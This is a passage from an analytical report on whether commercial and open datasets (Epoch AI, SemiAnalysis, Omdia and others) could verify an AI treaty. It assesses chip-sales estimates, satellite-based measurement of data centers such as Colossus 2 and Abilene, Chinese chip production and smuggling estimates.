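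Nvidia's later figure of 6 million Blackwells is open to similar doubt. Epoch AI takes it as the number shipped through October 2025, but *NVIDIA at GTC October*, a summary of the event, describes it as the number Nvidia expected to ship in the first five quarters of production. If the summary is right, some of those chips had not shipped by October, and Epoch's apparent undercount of 15% is at least partly due to the difference in dates.

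Even with clear definitions, an outsider usually can't reproduce a commercial estimate. Epoch AI found several analysts' estimates for Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, but gave them no uncertainty intervals because the analysts "do not publish the underlying models". For the same reason, a party accused on the basis of such an estimate couldn't check it for mistakes.

Research subscriptions also commonly restrict what a client may republish, so a treaty body might buy a dataset and then be unable to show the relevant rows to the party it was questioning. Before relying on the data, it would need to negotiate the right to share those rows and to keep a permanent snapshot.

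The public may also miss revisions to these estimates. People still quote the estimate for 2024 that Omdia made before the year ended. If Omdia later corrected it for subscribers, readers of the newspaper articles would not know.

### Advantages over open data

Commercial analysts can get information that a nonprofit would struggle to get, because server makers and distributors talk to them and clients pay for more detail than most public data contain. For example, Omdia gave separate estimates for ByteDance and Tencent of about 230,000 Nvidia chips each, according to Fortune (2024), whereas Epoch AI's ownership data group Chinese companies together. Omdia also estimated that Microsoft bought 96,000 of AMD's MI300 chips and Meta bought 173,000. At $10,000–15,000 each, these AMD chips would together have cost $2.7–4.0 billion, which is plausible given that AMD's AI chips brought in over $5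 billion that year.

The best argument for using commercial data is how accurate two firms' estimates were for Amazon's Trainium2 chip. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast from packaging orders that TSMC would make 1.1 million of these chips that year. SemiAnalysis estimated that 2025 production was about four times that of 2024. Together, these estimates imply about 275,000 chips in 2024 and just under 1.4 million over the two years, almost exactly Amazon's own figure. Epoch AI's first estimate was 2.5 million. Estimating from factory data would have prevented this large overestimate, though one success doesn't prove that the method is reliable.

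Paying clients also give these firms a reason to be accurate. A subscribing cloud company can compare the estimate of its purchases with its own records, and an investor who loses money on a bad forecast may cancel. But investors care most about growth. A firm that undercounts by 25% every year would still get the growth rate right and might keep its clients. A treaty body checking compliance with a cap needs the actual number of chips. The firms' clients and investments can also create conflicts of interest.

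### How much open data depends on them

Epoch AI's sales and ownership estimates rely heavily on commercial figures, even though its method and results are public. Epoch AI draws on SemiAnalysis and the bank HSBC for Nvidia's prices. SemiAnalysis estimated that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips cost $3.2–3.5 million, while HSBC estimated $2.6 million. At HSBC's price, the same revenue would mean 23–35% more racks. Epoch AI subtracts the cost of networking and other parts, then uses a price range that reflects both estimates. For Huawei's chips, it combines outside analysts' counts directly.

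Epoch AI divided Nvidia's 2024 chips among the largest buyers by averaging Bloomberg's revenue shares with Omdia's chip counts. It first scaled Omdia's counts so that the five buyers together accounted for 45% of Nvidia's revenue. Scaling removes any error in Omdia's total but not errors in the buyers' proportions. For example, if Omdia missed more of Oracle's chips than of Microsoft's, Epoch AI's share for Oracle would be too low. Epoch AI has no other analyst's estimate for Oracle in 2024, and says it is less confident about Oracle than about the other large buyers.

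Two estimates that share an input can therefore agree and both be wrong. Suppose SemiAnalysis underestimates Nvidia's average price by 10%, and SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI both divide Nvidia's revenue by that price. Both would overcount the chips by 11%. TechInsights and Epoch AI likewise both start from Broadcom's revenue when they estimate Google's TPUs. A treaty body should find out where the prices, volumes and market shares in each estimate came from before it treats one estimate as support for another.

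Packaging data provide a partly independent check on the sales estimates. By Epoch AI's calculation, the four big designers already used over 90% of the available packaging in 2025. If they had made well over 10% more chips than Epoch estimates, they would have needed more packaging than existed. This limits how many chips the sales data could have missed, but only loosely, because estimates of packaging capacity at the end of 2025 vary by about 15%. The check also covers only chips packaged with TSMC's process or one of its few competitors, so a party with a secret packaging plant could make chips that neither method would count.

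## Finding and measuring data centers from satellite images and permits

Chips from a secret packaging plant would still need a building with power and cooling, and the largest AI data centers are easy to see from space. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate the power and computing capacity of individual sites. In late November 2026 it listed 99 sites, with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. Unlike the sales data, the list shows where chips are, so a treaty body could compare it with the sites a party declares.

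SpaceX's Colossus 2 is the largest site on the list, with about 1.5 million H100e. Epoch AI's general summary of its data is out of date and still lists New Carlisle as the largest, with 700,000. New Carlisle now has an estimated 818,000 H100e and ranks third.

### Finding the sites

Epoch AI's staff usually learn of a site from company announcements, news, social media or other databases, then search satellite images for its exact location. Epoch AI says its staff first heard of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times. They knew the county, so they searched images of it for freshly cleared land, found some large buildings, and recognised the design from an Amazon site in Indiana. They sometimes find sites by accident. While looking for a Meta data center in Ohio, they came across new ones belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

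From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse, but the equipment around it distinguishes it. AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling units, which have rows of fans on top, usually stand outside the building or on its roof. Backup generators form lines of plain rectangular boxes alongside. A substation connects the site to the electricity grid. American substations are open lots full of metal frames, but Chinese ones are often inside a building, as are some in the United Arab Emirates, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). An analyst who had only studied American sites might overlook these indoor substations.

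Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite have a resolution of ten metres, enough to show land clearing and new buildings. Counting the fans on a cooling unit takes a resolution of about 30 centimetres, and a recent commercial image that sharp can cost several thousand dollars. Buying such images for a whole country would be very expensive. According to the FAS report, analysts probably could not find even very large data centers from scratch, because the buildings are too generic. The method therefore works much better for measuring known sites than for finding secret ones.

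### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how many chips a building can run. Epoch AI's analysts collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. They then calculate:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

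The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. To estimate the whole site's power, the analysts multiply IT power by 1.2 for big cloud companies such as Google and by 1.4 for others, unless they have better information.

Analysts can also use permits to estimate a data center's power demand. An American data center normally needs an air quality permit for its backup diesel generators, and the application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough backup to run the whole site. At the largest AI sites, though, backup capacity is increasingly well below peak demand, so an analyst who relied on it would underestimate the site's power demand. Permit applications can also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings, which images can't show before construction starts. But they are only available where a government requires them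 and puts them online. A government that wanted to hide a site could stop publishing permits much more easily than it could stop foreign companies from selling satellite images.

### From megawatts to H100-equivalents

Sometimes the owner discloses the number and type of chips. Otherwise the analysts work backwards from the power:

chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the other parts of each server, such as memory and ordinary processors. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the remaining computing equipment in the building. For Nvidia's GB200 servers, which contain Blackwell chips, the product of the two overheads is 1.74. The analysts then use the chips' peak 8-bit speed to convert the number of chips to H100e.

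Suppose an analyst counts 70 chillers at a site, each able to remove about 1.65 megawatts (MW) of heat, for a total of 115 MW. If the cooling overhead is assumed to be 1.15, the IT power is 100 MW. A GB200 chip draws up to 1,200 watts, or 2,088 watts with both overheads, so the site could run about 48,000 chips. At 2.53 H100e per chip, that is 121,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) gives similar figures for the first building at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses: 103 MW, 50,000 chips and 127,000 H100e.

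Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% interval extends a factor of 1.54 in either direction, which is about as wide as the typical interval in the sales data.

The type of chip adds to the error. The analysts usually have to guess it from who owns the site and when it opened. By Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt supports about 790 H100e at New Carlisle and about 1,240 at Abilene, because Abilene's chips do more computing for the same power. An analyst with no idea which kind of chip a site had might take the middle of that range, about 990, and treat the range itself as a 90% interval. If this error is independent of the error in power, the results for the 100 MW site are:

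| Step | Estimate | 90% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 100 MW | 65–154 MW | 2.4 |
| Chips, if they are GB200s | 48,000 | 31,000–74,000 | 2.4 |
| H100e, if the chips are GB200s | 121,000 | 79,000–187,000 | 2.4 |
| H100e, if the type of chip is unknown | 99,000 | 61,000–161,000 | 2.6 |

This uncertainty would not matter for enforcing the MIRI draft's hardware limit of 16 H100e, since even the lowest figure is thousands of times higher. But if the owner had declared 80,000 H100e, the treaty body could not tell from the estimate whether the true figure was 80,000 or 120,000, because both would fit about equally well.

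Owners can also replace the chips without changing much that a satellite can see. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has 199,000 H100 equivalents and 237 MW of IT power. Epoch AI expects the site to have 904,000 H100 equivalents and 395 MW by late 2028. Its computing capacity would then have grown 4.5-fold, while its power would have grown by two-thirds. A treaty that limited each site's power would need to lower the limit as chips improved, or it would permit more computing every year.

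### How accurate the estimates have been

The cooling model's best result comes from one of the buildings in Omaha. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and Epoch AI used these to calculate a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. According to a permit, the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, that is 48,160 cooling tons of 4,396 watts each, or 211.7 MW, which is less than 1% more than Epoch AI's figure.

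Google's Omaha data center is one of only two cases in which Epoch AI had a true figure for cooling capacity, and the model was almost exactly right in both. But these cases test only the first step of the calculation. The Omaha permit doesn't show how much of the cooling the computers need, or which chips Google installed.

For other sites, the analysts compared the model's estimates with less direct reference values, such as the IT power implied by a known number of chips. The estimates were between 77% and 118% of those values. The errors were larger before the analysts adjusted the model, partly to fit the same data, so this range probably overstates the model's accuracy on new sites. Epoch AI's broader factor of 1.4 seems a fairer guide. The product specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two in either direction, although Epoch AI has not seen any that large when it identified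 the equipment correctly.

Estimating power from cooling equipment gave the wrong answer at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, which remove much more heat for their size, so the model put the site at 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) now gives the first building 369 MW of IT power, about a quarter of the original estimate. Lockwood, who keeps online notes about large computing sites, thinks Fairwater is a project that Microsoft had planned at 450 MW. That would be consistent with 369 MW for the computers and a total of about 1.2 times that.

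The analysts noticed the mistake because the result was absurd. With an error of a factor of 1.8, the figure might have looked plausible and stayed in the database. The factor of 1.4 probably doesn't account for many errors of this kind, so a treaty body should have a second analyst identify the cooling equipment independently before it relies on an estimate.

Having several sources for the same site also helps. Epoch AI has six for Abilene, including statements about its power, the cooling model and the chip model. Their estimates of each building's total power range from 139 to 190 MW, and the analysts settled on 147 MW. In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, had been delivered to the customer. That is exactly 103 MW per building, which confirms the figure in the database. But that figure originally came from Crusoe, the company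 that built the site, so Oracle's statement doesn't test the cooling model.

Colossus 2 is a better test. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* reported 119 air-cooled chillers on site by 22 August 2025 and put their capacity at roughly 200 MW, enough for about 110,000 GB200 chips. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in an image from early September and also estimated 200 MW. In 2026 SpaceX, which by then owned the site, reported in a stock market filing that the first cluster had about 110,000 GB200s and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the servers alone and multiplies it by 1.14 for overhead, which gives 239 MW of IT power. The estimate from the chillers was 16% below that, well within a factor of 1.4.

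### The dispute over Colossus 2

In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 was the first gigawatt-scale AI computing cluster and would reach 1.5 gigawatts by April, according to Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world*. Epoch AI's analysts disagreed, citing a satellite image that suggested the site had only 350 MW of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. For Musk to be right, the actual cooling capacity would have had to be almost three times that estimate, a larger error than the product specifications allow.

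SpaceX's filing later supported Epoch AI. It described a first cluster of 210 MW and a second of 220 MW. The next phase, with 220,000 or more chips, was still only planned, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. The servers at Colossus 2 therefore could not have drawn much more than 430 MW in January, even if both clusters had been running.

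Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates the site's IT power at 239 MW in January, 490 MW in April and 946 MW in June. The January figure is lower than the 350 MW of cooling because some of the cooling equipment was installed before the chips that needed it. The June figure comes from the filing's plan for the next phase, which Epoch AI checked against the site's cooling, which could support about 850 MW, and its power supply, which could support about 900 MW. The images made the plan plausible, but on their own they would have given a lower estimate.

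In a quarterly report a few months after the filing, SpaceX put its total capacity at 1.4 GW. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 in June, plus the 340 MW that its *Colossus 1* (2026) gives for the older site, comes to about 1.3 GW. The figures are close if SpaceX meant IT power. If SpaceX meant the power of whole sites, Epoch AI's estimates are too high, because adding 40% for cooling and other overhead would bring them to 1.8 GW. A treaty would have to specify which kind of power parties should declare.

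A treaty body could use images in the same way to question a declaration. In another example from the FAS report, the company Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete at the data center it was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from 3 April shows that the foundations were unfinished, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", which a treaty body could find out by asking.

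Images have also led a company to change its behaviour. Regulators had offered xAI permits for 15 gas turbines at Colossus 1, which it then owned, but aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Opponents of the turbines had hired a plane to take the aerial photographs, which would be hard to do over a country that didn't want to be inspected.

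Sources can disagree even on a simple count. In April 2026, campaign groups sued over the turbines that power Colossus 2. They believed there were 33. The state regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 in images from mid-May. Some turbines may have arrived between the counts, so a treaty body would need to compare images and declarations from the same date.

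### Forecasts of new capacity

Epoch AI also forecasts when sites will open. Those running an agreement could use such forecasts to decide where to send inspectors next, and large sites take long enough to build to make this practical. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt for the sites Epoch AI had tracked by November 2025. Later data can test the forecasts in the same post. For the one-gigawatt milestones, the table converts Epoch AI's later figures for IT power into total site power.

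| Milestone | Forecast in November 2025 | Epoch AI's later data |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 reaches 1 gigawatt for the whole site | February 2026 | Between April and June 2026 |
| First Fairwater building opens | March 2026 | April 2026 |
| Meta's Prometheus site reaches 1 gigawatt | May 2026 | Not yet reached in late November 2026 |
| Abilene reaches 1 gigawatt | July 2026 | Between September and November 2026 |
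| Fairwater is complete | September 2027 | Now forecast for May 2028 |

All five forecasts were too early, including the one for Colossus 2, on which Epoch AI had been nearly as optimistic as Musk. Forecasts that rely on companies' permits and announcements will tend to be early, because construction often falls behind schedule. A treaty body could correct for this by adding a few months. Epoch AI forecast size more accurately. It expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and its latest estimate is 1.475 million.

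Plans also change. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that Fairwater's four buildings would draw 3.3 gigawatts by late 2027, but called this projection more speculative than its other estimates. By May 2026, satellite images showed that Microsoft had regraded the land for a new design. Epoch AI now expects eleven buildings with about 2.3 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* reports that OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts. Microsoft has since joined Crusoe in a 900 MW project next door.

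### How much of the world's computing the list covers

Epoch AI's dataset covered 13 American sites when it launched in November 2025. They had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100 equivalents that chip companies had delivered worldwide, a share Epoch AI gave as about 15%. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* (2026) counted 75 sites on three continents in August 2026. By September, the dataset covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for 6 November was 45%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%.

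Suppose the listed sites hold 10 million H100e. If that is 45% of the total, another 12 million are elsewhere. If it is 78%, 3 million are elsewhere, and if it is 30%, 23 million are. Epoch AI's range for the computing missing from its list therefore spans a factor of eight. Much of the uncertainty arises because Epoch AI divides its estimate of the listed sites' capacity by its estimate of chip sales.

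A treaty body could therefore use the list to show that a site exists, but not that there are no others. If a party left a listed site out of its declaration, the treaty body would have images, an address and good grounds to ask about it. Even a declaration that matched the list perfectly would prove very little, because at least a fifth of the world's computing, and perhaps 70%, is at sites that Epoch AI has not examined.

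Some of the gap is deliberate, because Epoch AI leaves out, with a few exceptions, data centers that opened before 2024 and planned ones where construction hasn't begun. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, although Epoch AI accepts smaller ones abroad and has studied Huawei's Horinger site in China. Coverage is probably much better for the largest sites. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI says it believes the data include most of the sites that have held, or will hold, the record for size between 2024 and 2028.

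The older GPU Clusters database, which Pilz and colleagues described in 2025, covers less computing, about 10–20% of the world total according to Tech Jacks Solutions, which cites Epoch AI's documentation. Its compilers worked mainly from company disclosures and press reports, so it includes clusters whose buildings nobody has located. It also depends more on owners' announcements, which can be premature. Colossus 2's owner announced that it had reached one gigawatt months before it did. A treaty body could use the older database to look for clusters that a party had forgotten or concealed, then check their size with images.

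The number of sites also depends on how a site is defined. Epoch AI groups buildings that share an owner or operator and are less than about 10 kilometres apart. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes a ranking that treats Google's campuses around Omaha, including those across the river in Iowa, as a single site, and does the same around Columbus, Ohio. These are the two largest sites in the country in that ranking, but neither is among Epoch AI's top five. If an agreement limited the size of each site, a company might comply under one definition and exceed the limit under the other.

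### Small sites, hidden cooling and unknown tenants

Epoch AI warns that sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing. They attract less press coverage, and some are in ordinary office or industrial buildings. Fifty 20 MW sites would together have more IT power than Colossus 2 had in June. No satellite could pick out a group of chips at MIRI's limit of 16 H100e, which, at the efficiencies of New Carlisle and Abilene, would need only 13 to 20 kilowatts, about as much as a few electric ovens.

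Even a large data center may have no cooling equipment that is visible from outside. Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside, and the cooling model doesn't cover it. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly. That may be true for companies that want the cheapest building, but a party trying to hide a site could accept a less efficient design.

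Images also don't show who uses the chips, and rental contracts are often secret. Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site as speculative and OpenAI's use of Fairwater as likely. Anthropic, SpaceX's AI division and the software company Cursor all use Colossus 2. To enforce a limit on each developer, the treaty body would need to know each one's share of the chips as well as its name.

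Ordinary satellite images also can't show what the chips are doing. Analysts sometimes infer from parked cars that a building has opened, but little changes on the outside once it is running. The FAS report suggests further research on thermal images. In March 2026, the British company SatVu launched a satellite that can map heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, which might show whether a building's chillers are working. But chips training a banned model give off the same kind of heat as chips answering customers' questions, so inspectors would need access to the computers or their records to tell the difference.

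## How well the trackers cover China

Any agreement that limited AI development would have to bind both the United States and China, but the trackers have better sources for the United States. American companies and local authorities publish accounts, permits and statements to investors. Chinese equivalents are scarcer, mostly in Chinese, and sometimes disappear after foreigners cite them. When staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) charted Epoch AI's data on computing clusters, they told readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds. They left China out of a second chart, on clusters planned through 2030, because they had too little information about its plans.

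The gap is widest for chips and sites. For models it is narrower, and in one respect reversed.

### Chinese models

Several leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Outsiders can therefore count the parameters themselves and have to trust the developer only about the number of training tokens. DeepSeek published both tokens and chip-hours for V3, so both formulas for training compute could be tried on it. Under Epoch AI's rules, a record this detailed should get the "Confident" label. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish neither parameters nor tokens for their leading models, so estimates of those models' training compute are much rougher.

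The difference affects comparisons between countries. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the training compute of the notable models in Epoch AI's database and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. Such a sum leaves out models that have no estimate, which in mid-2025 included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it can understate the American share.

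Epoch AI's criteria for notable models could make it harder for Chinese models to qualify, however. One way to qualify is to cost at least 1% as much to train as the most expensive model so far. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, V3's main training phase cost $5.3 million. Grok 4's estimated 246 million chip-hours would cost $492 million at the same rate, and 1% of that is $4.9 million. A new model as cheap as V3 would therefore only just qualify on cost, and one that cost less than $4.9 million would have to meet another criterion.

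Language is another obstacle. Ríos and colleagues found that, of the notable developers they checked, only Zhipu AI mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips in its training documents. They also found that some information about other developers' use of these chips appears only in Chinese-language announcements, which a search in English would miss.

Some Chinese claims are also hard to turn into a compute estimate. Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* tests this claim against technical papers and supply-chain data. Those two numbers alone are too little to estimate training compute closely. If the model used 5% of its parameters for each token and trained on 15 trillion tokens, both close to V3's figures, training took about 4.5×10^24 FLOP. If the cluster ran for three months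 at 30% utilisation, and its chips were as fast as Huawei's best, it performed about 9×10^25 FLOP. The second estimate is 20 times the first, and the EU threshold lies between them.

### Rival counts of Huawei's chips

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend 910B and the faster 910C. Analysts disagree about how many it made in 2025. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis article, puts the total at 805,000. Epoch AI estimates about 800,000 and reports lower estimates from the research firm Bernstein (700,000) and the US Commerce Department (200,000). The last column of the table converts each count to H100e using the ratios implied by Epoch AI's totals, about 0.35 for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C.

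| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | All Ascends | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 550,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| US Commerce Department | No split | No split | 200,000 | 70,000–150,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |

Bernstein counted 13% fewer chips than SemiAnalysis, but its estimate of their total computing power is about 30% lower because it thought more of the chips were the weaker kind. Bloomberg's figure of about 300,000 910Cs is closer to Bernstein's. Epoch AI prefers SemiAnalysis's estimate because it is explained in far more detail, while the others appeared publicly only as single numbers in news reports. This preference is sensible, but it leaves Epoch AI dependent on one firm. Epoch AI's 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e excludes Bernstein's estimate, so it seems too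 narrow given how much specialists disagree.

Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. Huawei obtained many of its dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Patel and colleagues put the number at more than 2.9 million and say the supply violated US export controls. A 910B contains one such die and a 910C two, so the chips that SemiAnalysis counts for 2024 and 2025 together would need about 2 million. The TSMC dies could have been enough for all of them, so the number of chips made entirely in China could have been low. Patel and colleagues nonetheless reject the figure of 200,000, arguing that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, could exceed it with a small part of its advanced capacity.

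A treaty would have to specify whether it limits Chinese chip production, which covers only dies made in China, or China's installed base, which includes every Ascend regardless of where its dies were made.

The supply of memory puts a rough ceiling on the total. According to Patel and colleagues, China acquired 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory from abroad, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and enforcement of US controls. Patel and colleagues expected China's own memory industry to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI also treats memory as the main limit on Huawei's output, and calculates that even smuggling ten times the domestic supply in 2028 would bring that output to only about 11% of Nvidia's. A treaty body could therefore learn a lot about Chinese chip production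 from exporters' records of memory shipments.

Converting Ascends to H100e adds another uncertainty. Published speeds for the 910B in 16-bit arithmetic range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second. Huawei hasn't published an 8-bit speed for the 910C, so Epoch AI assumes that it is twice the 16-bit speed. If the 910C is no faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit arithmetic, the estimate of Huawei's 2025 output falls from 530,000 H100e to 300,000 for the same number of chips.

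These numbers are also used in the debate over US export controls, and some of the people citing them take sides. Patel and colleagues call for tighter controls on memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* opposes selling Nvidia's H200 to China and argues that three million H200s would exceed everything China could produce before 2028 or 2029. A treaty body that took its figure for Huawei from this debate would need a second source with no position on the controls.

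### Cambricon and the smaller designers

Cambricon, a listed company in Beijing, discloses more about its chip volumes than Nvidia does. Its 2025 annual report says the company produced 127,673 chips, up 409.84% from 2024, and sold 117,436. That growth rate implies it produced about 25,000 chips in 2024.

The sales figure includes small chips for devices outside data centers. Epoch AI estimates from their revenue that about 7,200 were sold and subtracts them, which leaves 110,000 of Cambricon's main AI chip, the Siyuan 590. A further check supports the 2024 estimate. Cambricon's largest customer provided 79.1% of its revenue that year, and outside reports say that ByteDance, widely thought to be that customer, bought about 20,000 of the 25,000 chips, or 80%. The 2025 sales amount to only 29,000 H100e, at 0.26 H100e per chip, so China's best-documented chips make up a small part of its computing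 power.

Many other Chinese designers don't appear in Epoch AI's sales data. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives figures for eight of them, led by Alibaba's T-Head with 470,000 chips and Baidu's Kunlunxin with 200,000. Together the eight have shipped about a million chips, equivalent to 160,000 H100s. That is less than 1% of the world total but 18% of ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese-made chips. A global tracker can reasonably leave them out, but under an agreement the omission would favour China.

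### Smuggled chips

Smugglers do not publish sales figures, so analysts work from court cases and journalism. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This median estimate is about a third of China's total computing power. It combines evidence on chips that left the legal supply chain with evidence on chips for sale in China.

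Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), were diverted or went missing. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that computing power. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, about 141,000 H100e. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports. Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves 50,000 chips, or 111,000 H100e, unexplained.

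Epoch AI then adjusts for allegations that are false or overstated, and for smuggling that nobody has detected. A simplified version shows which adjustment matters most. Suppose three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the others reached China, and that 80% of what the reports allege is accurate. That leaves about 153,000 H100e of detected smuggling, and the total is this number divided by the share of smuggling that gets detected:

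| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled, H100e |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI estimates a median of 530,000 from this line of evidence, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about the detection rate could produce nearly the whole range. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, so Epoch AI's median rate of 25% draws on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The report's text gives an interval of 10–80% for the detection rate, while a note gives 10–60%.

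The second line multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It then allows for buyers who arranged their own smuggling without a seller. The result is a median of 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The combined interval is narrower than either of these because Epoch AI averages random draws from the two distributions. Averaging is reasonable if the two lines of evidence are independent, so that their errors partly cancel out. But they overlap, because several of the same cases appear in both and some of the chips that journalists saw on sale may have been Supermicro's. A range covering both results would run from 180,000 to 2.3 million.

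Other estimates offer less confirmation than their similarity suggests, because the estimates partly build on one another. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. In one search, CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips in Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it called the data patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and reached 452,000 H100e through 2025, while Epoch AI based part of its second line on the CNAS method. A single new case can also change an estimate considerably, as when ChinaTalk raised its figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro indictment.

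Trade statistics are more independent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the $3.2 billion difference were all servers like those in the Supermicro case, it would equal about 180,000 H100e. The records may differ for innocent reasons, such as how each country treats goods in transit. But the import figure comes from Chinese customs, so it would be hard for Beijing to dismiss as a foreign estimate.

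### The H20 and the unit of account

Nvidia's H20, which it designed for China, has about 15% of the speed of an H200 but very fast memory, and memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can answer users' questions. ChinaTalk, which uses Epoch AI's figures for legal sales, estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s. These count as only 224,000 H100e, although ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 for running finished models. Counting each H20 as one H100 for that purpose would raise the estimate of China's capacity to run models by almost 1.3 million H100e.

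A limit in H100e would therefore let a party hold nearly seven H20s in place of each H100. The MIRI draft partly closes this gap by also limiting a group of chips to the total memory of 16 H100s. An H20 has at least as much memory as an H100, so an owner could keep at most about 16 H20s outside monitored facilities, instead of more than a hundred.

Counting in H100e probably overstates what Huawei's Ascend chips can do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of computing power, but only by rated speed, which may not match real performance. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips delayed the training of its next model. Overstating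 the Ascends doesn't cancel out understating the H20s, because the two errors concern different uses.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows how much an outsider can learn about a Chinese site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that in August 2026 it had 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100e. Several kinds of evidence went into those numbers:

| Question | Main evidence |
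|---|---|
| Which parts of the campus hold AI chips? | Satellite images of the cooling equipment |
| Which buildings are running? | Images of moving fans, water vapour and parked cars |
| How much IT power do they have? | The cooling model |
| Which chips do they contain? | Inference from the owner and from what was available |
| How full are the buildings? | A reported rack occupancy of 76% for the surrounding district |
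| When will the next building open? | A local government notice, plus three months |

The images are good evidence that the buildings are working. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured traces in the picture. Epoch AI saw such traces on Building 1 in June 2025, on Building 4 in May 2026 and on Building 5 in August 2026. It also used images to rule out the northern zone of the campus, which lacks the heavy cooling that AI chips need.

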